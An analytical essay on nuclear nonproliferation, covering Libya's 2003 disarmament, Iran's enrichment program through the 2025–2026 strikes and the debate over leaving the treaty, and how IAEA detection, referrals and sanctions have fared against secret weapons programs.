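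The 2003 deal barely came up when President Obama and his advisers debated whether to intervene. Obama recalls in his memoirs that a few younger staff members worried that attacking Libya might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on. Qaddafi had foreseen the danger better than Obama and his advisers did. According to Saif, one of his father's hardest considerations in 2003 was that disarming might make it easier for Western powers to support a popular revolt.

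A nuclear-armed Libya would probably have been safer from attack. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks other states would have been much more reluctant to bomb it. But Libya had no bomb to give up in 2003, so the question is whether it could have built one by 2011.

On the most optimistic Libyan estimate, the country was five years from a nuclear weapon in late 2003 and could have had one by 2008. Some intelligence estimates at the time gave 2007, though analysts later decided that they had overrated the program. The record of deliveries makes either date very unlikely. The United States was already pressing Pakistan to shut Khan down by late 2003, so Libya would have had to find another source of rotating parts and uranium hexafluoride, or learn to make them. It would then have had to run thousands of centrifuges, though it had not managed to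 finish any of its three small cascades. It would have had to do all this under American sanctions, with Western intelligence agencies watching. Even the eight years to 2011 would probably not have been enough for a program that had failed repeatedly over the previous thirty.

An unfinished program might still have made governments more cautious in 2011, particularly if they were unsure how far it had got. It could just as easily have given them another reason to attack, as suspicions about Iraq had in 2003. By disarming, Qaddafi therefore lost a bargaining chip rather than a deterrent that he had or was likely to have soon, and he got no lasting protection in return.

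### What other governments concluded

North Korea's state news agency said in 2016 that the governments of Saddam and Qaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after giving up their nuclear programs, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also said that Iran would not follow Libya's path. In 2018 Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, recommended Libya as the best example to follow, and the North Korean government and some American analysts objected, according to the introduction to Tobey's *Intelligence and Policy Community Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2018).

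North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices before Qaddafi fell in 2011, so Libya's fate cannot explain why it built the bomb. North Korea's leaders also have an obvious interest in citing Libya to justify keeping their weapons. Nuclear bargaining continued after Qaddafi's fall, and Iran accepted limits on its program in 2015. But Iran kept its centrifuges and could resume the work if the other side broke the deal, whereas Libya had shipped its equipment abroad and had nothing left to withhold.

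The deal's supporters hoped it would become a model. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) presented it as proof that a government could end its weapons program without being overthrown. But Bush and Blair had both left office by the time NATO began bombing Libya in 2011. After that, any leader considering a similar offer had to ask whether the promise would still hold after the people who made it had left office.

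## Iran: moving close to a bomb while staying in the treaty

Iran bought its first centrifuge designs from A.Q. Khan's network in 1987, four years before Libya's first deal with Khan. Unlike Libya, Iran had engineers who could learn to build and run the machines. It worked secretly on a weapon until 2003, then did most of its nuclear work under inspection. By June 2025 it had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs, though nobody has shown that it had decided to build one. Israel and the United States then bombed its enrichment plants, and inspectors have not seen the uranium since.

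### A bomb within reach

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970, and its governments have always argued that Article IV gives it a right to enrich uranium. Because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, a member can develop most of what it needs for a bomb while under inspection, stopping before only the last steps, which have no civilian explanation. "They can go right up to the brink," John Erath, a former US official, said of treaty members in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *After US and Israeli strikes* (2025).

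Iran gave a civilian reason for each level of enrichment. It said it needed low-enriched uranium for power reactors, uranium enriched to 20 percent for a research reactor in Tehran, and uranium enriched to 60 percent for medical isotopes. The research reactor did run on 20 percent fuel, and talks on getting that fuel from abroad had failed. The other reasons were weaker. Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power plant, and few outside experts believe Iran needed hundreds of kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium for medicine.

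Latency gives a government some of a bomb's bargaining power without an open break with the treaty. It also lets leaders put off a decision they may disagree about. But it works as a threat only if other governments can see it, and for years Iran's enemies could learn from the IAEA's quarterly reports how much uranium Iran had. They could not tell from the numbers whether Iran meant to stop, which gave them a reason to attack before it went further.

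### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Natanz was an enrichment plant. At Arak, Iran was preparing to make heavy water for a planned reactor well suited to producing plutonium. Western intelligence agencies probably knew about some of this already. When Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited Natanz in February 2003, the pilot plant had more than 100 centrifuges installed, and Iran was building underground halls for about 50,000 more.

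Building the plants was not in itself a breach, because the reporting rule Iran then followed required a state to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Iran's breaches concerned smaller activities. It had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had used some to test centrifuges at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. Iran renovated the workshop before letting inspectors take samples, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. Iran said the uranium came from contaminated parts it had bought abroad, and the IAEA later largely accepted this for the highly enriched particles. By November 2003 the agency had established that Iran had hidden its centrifuge work for 18 years.

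In October 2003, with American troops in neighbouring Iraq, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol. The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. On 24 September the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. It reported Iran to the Security Council the following February, and Iran stopped applying the protocol.

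In July 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and in December it imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions. The treaty did not prohibit enrichment under inspection, but Iran's enrichment now violated binding Council resolutions. Iran called the resolutions illegitimate and kept enriching.

Iran also went on hiding nuclear facilities. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier. Iran had accepted a stricter reporting rule in 2003 but argued that it had gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007. The IAEA replied that a state could not change the rule on its own.

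### Work on the weapon itself

In its final assessment of Iran's past weapons work, published on 2 December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It found no credible indications that such work continued after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it. American intelligence agencies had reached a similar view in 2007, when they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003.

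Two weeks after the assessment, the IAEA Board prematurely closed its inquiry, partly so that that year's nuclear deal could go ahead. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and its documents described a plan for five warheads. Iran called the documents forgeries. But inspectors who followed up on possible undeclared sites found traces of processed uranium that Iran never credibly explained. In May 2025 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, reported that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. He also reported no credible indications that such a program was still running.

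Iran clearly defected before 2003. Its conduct afterwards is harder to classify, because it stopped the coordinated weapons work but kept the people who had done it and continued to develop enrichment.

### What the 2015 deal limited

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits much tighter than the treaty's in return for relief from sanctions.

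| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, weighed as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 older machines at Natanz, out of about 19,000 Iran had installed | 10 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing; the Arak reactor's core removed and the reactor redesigned | 15 years for reprocessing |
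| Monitoring of centrifuge production | Continuous | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | Continuous | 25 years |

The permitted stock contained about 203 kg of uranium, not counting the fluorine. At 3.67 percent enrichment, that included roughly 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched material. The American government estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before it.

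Under the deal, Iran again applied the Additional Protocol. If it refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, a commission of the deal's members could decide the matter by majority vote, and the whole process could take no more than 24 days. Inspectors also tracked centrifuge parts, and uranium from the mine onward, so Iran would have had to hide an entire chain of production to supply a secret plant.

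The negotiators also designed the deal so that Russia and China could not protect Iran by blocking a Security Council resolution, as they had protected North Korea in 2003. Any member of the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

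Opponents of the deal objected that its limits would expire and leave Iran with a large, legal enrichment industry. The deal did accept considerable latency, but it is unclear what else was available, since neither sanctions nor Security Council orders had stopped Iran from enriching uranium between 2006 and 2013.

### From 3.67 to 60 percent

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water. Trump mainly objected that the deal would expire and did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups.

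Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve its trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limit on its stockpile and then the limit on enrichment level. In February 2021 it again stopped applying the Additional Protocol, under a law passed after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led its old weapons work. In April, days after sabotage at Natanz that Iran attributed to Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent.

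That figure sounds as if a third of the work remains before the 90 percent typical of weapons. Counting atoms shows why very little does. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium about 7 are uranium-235, and enrichment removes the others. If a plant kept all seven, the number of unwanted atoms left at any level would be:

*unwanted atoms left = 7 ÷ (share of uranium-235) − 7*

| Level | Uranium-235 atoms | Unwanted atoms left | Unwanted atoms removed |
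|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7 percent | 7 | 993 | 0 |
| 3.67 percent, the 2015 limit | 7 | 184 | 809 |
| 20 percent | 7 | 28 | 965 |
| 60 percent | 7 | about 5 | 988 |
| 90 percent | 7 | about 1 | 992 |

At 60 percent enrichment, a plant has removed 988 of the 993 unwanted atoms and needs to remove only about four more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, which changes the exact numbers but not the pattern. Even the 2015 limit on enrichment allowed Iran to do about four-fifths of this removal, so the limit on its stockpile mattered just as much.

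The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began in June 2025. The amount of uranium-235 in it was:

*440.9 kg × 0.60 = about 265 kg*

*265 kg ÷ 25 kg per significant quantity = 10.6*

This arithmetic is consistent with Grossi's warning, quoted in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), that the stock could supply up to ten bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb. *Better Than Nothing Deals*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, puts the number at roughly twelve, which implies about 22 kg of uranium-235 per weapon. Iran would still have had to enrich the material further, turn it into metal and build a working device. Outside estimates of how long that would take ranged from months to years.

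The 2015 deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent until January 2031, but Iran was making 60 percent uranium ten years before that date. Critics of the deal had warned about the years after it expired. Iran chose to do this when it could have responded to American sanctions in other ways. Still, there is little sign that it would have enriched to 60 percent if the United States had stayed in the deal.

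### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

The Trump administration opened new talks with Iran in April 2025. According to The Iran Primer's *Timeline US Iran Nuclear Talks*, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi led Iran's team and Oman mediated. The main dispute was whether Iran could keep enriching uranium at all.

On 12 June the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. It based the finding on Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces at undeclared sites, but did not yet report Iran to the Security Council. The same day, Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts. Iran and the United States had been due to hold another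 round of talks two days later.

Israel's government said that Iran was close to a weapon and that Israel had to act, but the public evidence did not establish that Iran was close. The American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. Grossi said during the war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel could answer that proof might come too late, because Iran had so little enrichment left to do.

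American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been running. Iran did not say what had happened to the uranium. In July it enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, then decided case by case where inspectors could go.

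### UN sanctions return

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the 2015 deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions. Iran tried to keep the sanctions from returning. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume after the attacks (Ahmadova, 2025, *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material*). The agreement did not satisfy the Europeans, and the UN sanctions of 2006 to 2010 were restored on 28 September.

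As the mechanism's designers intended, Russia and China could not stop it. But both countries joined Iran in calling the move invalid, arguing that the Europeans had failed to keep their own side of the deal. Governments have since disagreed about whether the sanctions are in force, which weakens the sanctions where Iran does most of its trade.

In November the IAEA Board told Iran to account for its uranium and the bombed sites "without delay", according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025). Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement over. It continued to admit inspectors to undamaged sites, but in a March statement published by the IAEA (2026), Grossi told the Board that the agency had not checked the enriched uranium for eight months and could give no assurance about the material at the damaged sites.

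### The war of 2026

By February 2026 the United States had assembled its largest fleet of warplanes in the region in decades while preparing for another round of talks in Geneva, according to the Associated Press' *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026). Grossi had attended indirect negotiations there on 17 February and offered advice on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, striking military and leadership targets and killing Khamenei and other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases and tightened its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

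The two governments signed a memorandum on 18 June to end the fighting and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that the period ended on 17 August without one. Strikes resumed in early September and later died down. Around the start of November, Iran called the American answer to its latest proposal for talks "inadequate", according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*.

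### A stockpile nobody can verify

Inspectors have lost "continuity of knowledge" at Iran's bombed sites. This is the unbroken run of measurements, seals and camera recordings that lets them confirm that material is the same material they measured before. All inspections in Iran stopped in February 2026. They resumed in June, but only at Bushehr, where inspectors made a routine visit, the IAEA (2026) told its Board.

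IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to check highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks in a row. The agency's figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate of Iran's stockpile as of 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), though news stories often present it as current. In June the agency told its members that it had no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, as quoted in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

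Grossi said in July that the agency believed the enriched uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). That is plausible, since diplomats had long thought that much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, and many governments watch the entrances by satellite. But the containers are small enough for a few people to move. Inspectors knew the amount almost to the kilogram before they lost track of the material, whereas in North Korea in 1992 they had not known how much plutonium there was.

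Iran has not declared the history of its new Isfahan plant, and IAEA staff still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. CFR reports that satellite pictures from January 2026 show repairs and new structures over damaged areas at Isfahan. This work could be meant to protect the site, clear it or recover material.

The VCDNP (2026), a research center in Vienna, warned before the treaty's review conference in April that the agency might never fully recover its knowledge of Iran's nuclear material. Former officials who had negotiated with Iran were a little more hopeful. They expected verification to be a "heavy slog" whose success would depend on how much access inspectors got (Furlong, *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks Will Be*).

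### The referral of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time since 2006. China, Russia and Niger voted against, eight members abstained, and one could not vote because it owed money to the agency. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the Board reported Iran because it had failed to cooperate with the inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

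The Board had made its finding 15 months earlier, so it was reporting a dispute about work done before 2004 while the location of enough uranium for ten bombs remained unknown. It did repeat its call for Iran to let the agency confirm that no material had gone missing. In *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, written for China's Xinhua agency, Diao and Shadati (2026) report that Iran's representative called the resolution a "political tool".

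Russia and China can veto new penalties, and Western governments consider the old UN sanctions already back in force. The referral has therefore had more effect on the debate inside Iran than on outside pressure.

### Should Iran leave?

FDD (2026), a Washington research group highly critical of Iran's government, notes that Iranian officials have threatened to leave the treaty several times since 2004. The threats became more concrete after the second war began. Flatoff (2026) reports in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* that Malek Shariati, a member of parliament, introduced a withdrawal bill weeks before the review conference opened in April. Others followed after the September referral, and one deputy asked for parliament's fastest procedure.

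Another deputy, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said in September that Iran would not leave the treaty, on instructions from higher officials. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) also reports his opinion that Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, because just announcing an exit would have harmful consequences. He is a minor figure, but his reasoning is sound for a government that wanted a bomb, since Iran's enemies could attack during the three months' notice.

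On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider withdrawing from the treaty, review defense strategy and build the necessary deterrent. This was more serious than a deputy's bill, though the Assembly does not decide nuclear policy. Four days later Stephen N R reported in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran had raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent.

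The government has been more cautious. Sputnik's *الخارجية الإيرانية* (2026) reports that on 15 November the foreign ministry said Iran would honor its commitments as long as it remained a member. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026) reports that on 23 November the ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said Iran had not decided to withdraw. He was answering questions about a summit at which Trump had discussed Iran with the Russian and Chinese presidents, and he said that Iran consults both countries but decides for itself.

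The chairman of parliament's national security committee said the same day that several withdrawal bills were ready and that parliament would act quickly once the leadership agreed, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the Supreme National Security Council, has tied withdrawal to a renewed attack. He said in September that Iran still followed Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons, but that nobody knew what would happen in the future.

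For now Iran has much of what withdrawal would give it, since inspectors are already absent from the sites that matter. It also keeps the standing of a treaty member that others have attacked, which helps it with Russia, China and many non-aligned governments. It would lose that standing if it left. Withdrawal would not prove that Iran had decided to build a bomb, as the scholar Sina Azodi points out in ExchangeMonitor's *Iran NPT exit could spur regional proliferation, scholar warns* (2026), but Israel and the United States would probably treat it as proof.

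### Iran's case

Nobody has publicly shown that Iran decided to build a nuclear weapon after 2003. Iran kept to the main limits of the 2015 deal for a year after the United States withdrew from it. Israel later bombed inspected sites two days before negotiations were due, and the United States joined in. Both countries attacked again in 2026, during talks. Grossi reminded the Board that IAEA members had resolved that armed attacks on nuclear facilities should never take place. In Sputnik's *بقائی* (2026), Baghaei complains that Iran has been a member of the treaty since 1970, yet its territory has been attacked and its scientists assassinated.

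In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blamed the attacks for the breakdown in inspections. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Iran promised to resume its obligations in full when conditions allowed.

The worry about targeting is reasonable, because an honest report on the uranium would have to say where it is. Responsible Statecraft, an American magazine opposed to the war, argues that such findings could guide the next strike. The United States had also just offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. Iran asked the agency to keep its work confidential, but the agency reports to a Board that can include the countries that attacked Iran.

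Iran's claim of full compliance is the weaker part of its case. Iran hid its centrifuge program for 18 years and told inspectors about Fordow only when others were about to expose it. It never explained the uranium traces, and the bombing cannot excuse that, because the questions were years old by 2025. The safeguards agreement also has no exception for a state under attack. On 19 November, the four Western governments told the Board that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of "stonewalling".

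The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures", which seems the best approach. Iran could start by allowing inspections at places where the uranium is unlikely to be. But any arrangement that eventually covers the stockpile needs some assurance that nobody will bomb it, which the agency cannot give.

### Did restraint work?

Iran has had the technical means to attempt a bomb for well over a decade, but no one has shown that it has used them. Pressure after the 2002 exposure probably helped end the coordinated weapons work. The 2015 deal then cut the stockpile to a fraction of what one bomb would need, with inspectors in place to confirm it. In May 2018 a reasonable observer would have said that restraint was working, although the deal let Iran keep its centrifuges.

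The deal added to the treaty failed first. According to an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American and Israeli leaders who pushed for leaving the deal cared little about the treaty, and Israel saw Iran's program as a threat in itself. Those who share Israel's view will answer that the treaty allowed the threat to grow. This is partly true, since the treaty sets no limit on how close a member may come to a bomb. Iran produced its 60 percent enriched uranium in inspected plants, and the Board's finding of June 2025 did not concern that enrichment.

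Military force did more damage to the enrichment plants than diplomacy had. It also ended the inspections that would show whether Iran is rebuilding. VCDNP thinks the war may have made the leadership more determined to get a bomb in the long term, as the raid on Osirak did in Iraq. That is a guess about new leaders, and CFR notes that their nuclear strategy may differ from Khamenei's. Iran also has fewer working plants and faces far more foreign surveillance than Iraq did in 1981.

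Even if inspectors return, they might not be able to determine whether Iran has diverted any uranium. Some of the stockpile may lie under rubble or have leaked from broken containers, so a shortfall would not prove diversion. A shortfall of one tenth would amount to about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity.

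## How the four programs were exposed and punished

Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran each hid weapons-related work for about ten years or more. The starting dates below are approximate because research usually turns into a weapons program gradually.

| | Iraq | North Korea | Libya | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of weapons-related work | 1981 | 1970s; plutonium reactor begun in 1980 | Early 1980s, after failed attempts to buy a bomb | About 1985 |
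| Year exposed | 1991 | 1992 | 2003 | 2002 |
| Years hidden | About 10 | About 12, counting from the reactor | About 20 | About 17 |
| What exposed it | Defeat in war, then foreign intelligence and a defector | IAEA samples, then satellite pictures | Spies in Khan's network, a seized ship, a confession | An exiled opposition group |
| Bomb material obtained | A few grams of plutonium, besides imported reactor fuel | Between 0.09 and 13 kg of plutonium by 1992, much more later | None | None when exposed; by 2025, 60 percent uranium for about ten bombs |
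| Main response | Disarmament ordered by the Security Council | A paid freeze in 1994; UN sanctions from 2006 | Commendation, and an end to sanctions | UN sanctions, the 2015 deal, air strikes |
| Outcome | Program destroyed; country invaded in 2003 | Left the treaty; a few dozen warheads | Program shipped abroad; government overthrown in 2011 | Still a member, with an unverified stockpile |

### Who found out first

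Inspectors found the first evidence of a breach themselves only in North Korea, and they needed American satellite pictures to follow it up. In the other three countries the first lead came from outside the IAEA. Roberts (2012) made the same count in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* and added that the IAEA had apparently met its own timely-detection goals in all four countries while the violations went on. Those goals set how quickly inspectors should notice material missing from a declared plant, so a state could break the rules elsewhere for years while the agency still met them.

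In July 2011 Herman Nackaerts, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said the system had been "manifestly failing in its primary objective" in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran. He noted that the worst cases occurred in countries with few declared nuclear plants and involved material that was exempt from inspection or never reported. The agency based its inspection effort on how much material a country declared, so countries that declared little got little attention.

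Inspectors can see one warning sign for themselves, which is obstruction, such as refusing access or samples without a good reason. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2013 that obstruction is by far the most important indicator that a state may be hiding something. It found such behavior in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria before the IAEA Board ruled against them. But obstruction tends to appear late, because a government has little to obstruct until inspectors ask about a particular place. Iraq is not on Carnegie's list. Before 1991, it had buildings that inspectors never asked to enter, so it did not need to turn them away.

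Outside leads still need checking by someone other governments trust. Roberts describes how intelligence agencies gave the IAEA documents in 2011 about foreign help with Iran's weapons research. Because the agencies kept their sources secret, a senior Iranian official could dismiss the whole affair as "100 percent political". Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was in 2002 about Iraq's aluminum tubes, which the inspectors assessed correctly.

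### Judging the treaty by detection

Critics usually judge the treaty by how many members try to build the bomb. On that measure each cheat whom inspectors expose counts as a failure, even though exposing cheats is their job. Peh and Park therefore propose judging the treaty and the IAEA by how well they detect violations. They divide detection into three parts:

- Screening means learning about a state from its choices, such as whether it joins the treaty or accepts the Additional Protocol.
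- Monitoring means collecting data on its declared activities.
- Verification means checking its declarations and investigating whatever does not fit.

Peh and Park start from a circular problem. Fear of punishment keeps governments from cheating, but other governments will take on the burden of punishing cheats only if there are few of them. Peh and Park argue that detection helps to start this cycle. It makes punishment easier by identifying the violator, discourages others by raising the risk of exposure, and reassures governments that their neighbors are complying. In 1993 the Security Council based its North Korea resolution on the IAEA's finding, so it did not have to rely on one government's intelligence.

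The argument fails for Iraq before 1991, as Peh and Park briefly concede. Uneventful inspections not only failed to expose Iraq's program but also gave other governments a reason to trust Iraq. Iraq's chief nuclear scientist had recommended staying in the treaty to gain that trust. Screening worked for India and Pakistan, whose refusal to join the treaty hinted at their intentions, but it did not help much with the four defectors, all of which had joined.

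Peh and Park end their study of North Korea in 2003 because they consider its treaty membership after that a political question. The later years are the hardest for their argument, because governments knew enough to act and did not stop the program. North Korea announced its first test, satellites have since followed the growth of its plants, and no government doubts that it has the bomb. Even before 2003, detection of the program had led to the 1994 deal, which confined inspectors to the frozen sites. Peh and Park think this kept inspectors from finding the secret enrichment work.

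It is fair to judge the IAEA by whether it detects violations. For the treaty as a whole, it matters whether exposure comes early enough for others to respond. Iraq, Libya and Iran had not produced enough material for a bomb when their programs came to light, though North Korea may have. This record is better than the long years of concealment suggest, although Iraq was exposed mainly because it had invaded Kuwait.

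Better technology alone may not improve on this. Roberts reports that the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the days inspectors spent in the field stayed roughly constant. He also notes that states under the Additional Protocol may get fewer routine inspections, which a patient cheat could exploit.

### Finding, referral, sanctions, force

According to Findlay, no case has followed the direct path from inspectors to Board to Security Council that the IAEA's statute lays out. The Board prefers to act by consensus and must give the accused state every reasonable chance to reassure it, so a ruling can take years. The Board ruled against North Korea within a year of the first suspicious samples, but needed three years for Iran and almost four for Syria. Findlay found that support for such rulings fell steadily from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in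 2011, and considers this strong evidence that the Board has become more politicized. But the cases also became less clear-cut. Inspectors in Iraq had photographed trucks carrying away the equipment, while those in Syria had to draw conclusions from a ruin.

Some states never receive a finding of noncompliance. South Korea disclosed in 2004, when it brought the Additional Protocol into force, that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium as recently as 2000 and had conducted other undeclared experiments dating back to 1979. The Board expressed "serious concern" but took no further action. To explain such differences, Kaplow (2015) argues that governments look at which nonproliferation agreements a violator has joined, and treat one that has joined many as a poor target for punishment because its record suggests that it shares their aims. South Korea had also volunteered the information,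 so the leniency was defensible, but governments that Washington distrusts can reasonably complain of a double standard.

Once the Board reports a case, the Council can ignore it, issue a nonbinding statement, demand cooperation, impose sanctions or authorize force. Findlay calls the Council a conservative body that would usually rather leave such cases to others. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran more than four years after the exiles' announcement. It first imposed them on North Korea thirteen and a half years after the Board's first finding, and by then the country had tested a bomb. The Council never penalized Libya or Syria for their nuclear work. Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait.

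The Council has never expressly authorized force in response to a breach of a safeguards agreement. Individual governments carried out air strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 and 2026 without asking the Council.

### Why vetoes stop the process

A permanent member of the Council may protect a violator because it values the relationship or fears that another member will use a resolution to justify a war. It rarely has to cast a veto. Findlay notes that the five permanent members also sit on the IAEA Board and usually coordinate the two bodies' actions in advance, so a proposal that one of them opposes tends to be weakened or dropped before a vote. In 2003 China blocked even a statement about North Korea in this way.

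The treaty's 2026 review conference could not punish anyone, but the same disagreements arose there, only over wording. The conference works by consensus, so every member in effect has a veto. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, circulated an early draft and cut it from 13 pages to eight over four weeks of talks in New York.

He issued the last version at midnight, as the final day began. It no longer included a paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). It still included a paragraph on Iran, in brackets because the wording had not been agreed. That paragraph, reproduced in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), expressed serious concern about unresolved non-compliance, called for a prompt return to compliance, and stressed that Iran "can never seek, develop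 or acquire any nuclear weapons".

Most of this only repeated the treaty and earlier statements by the IAEA Board. But the draft singled out Iran, and "never" could be read as applying even after Iran had lawfully withdrawn from the treaty. Iran rejected the sentence and wanted to restore an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected plants. The United States insisted on the sentence and opposed the condemnation. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, considers the American position a key reason for the failure.

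Viet could have put the draft to the conference and forced the objectors to reject it in public, but he decided not to, saying he wanted to stay neutral. He then proposed at least a procedural agreement on improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House. Chatham House adds that the conference might well have failed over something else even if members had settled the dispute about Iran. In 1985, by contrast, Washington and Moscow worked together to get an agreed text at a similarly tense time.

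Abolishing the veto over enforcement would not make a target's trading partners cooperate. No veto could stop the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, but Russia and China still rejected the sanctions.

### Sanctions and the programs that never started

The United States can impose sanctions without the Council's approval, but they seem to work poorly against nuclear weapons programs that are already under way. In *Stopping the Bomb*, Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, counted 22 cases of such sanctions, of which three succeeded, or about 14 percent. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss the book with Miller in *Roundtable XI-9*.

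Miller argues that this count misses most of the effect, because sanctions work mainly by deterring governments from starting a weapons program. Suppose 30 governments are tempted by the bomb and 25 drop the idea because they fear losing American aid and trade. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up. The visible success rate is one in five, although the threat and the sanctions together have stopped 26 of the 30. Governments that go ahead have already decided they can bear those losses.

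To test this, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) uses a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It mainly compares the years before and after the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions believable by passing laws that required penalties. Miller measures a country's dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. He finds that dependent countries became less likely to seek the bomb after the laws passed, as they should have if he is right. In his dissertation, Miller (2014) credits the threat of sanctions with most of the decline in the number of states seeking nuclear weapons.

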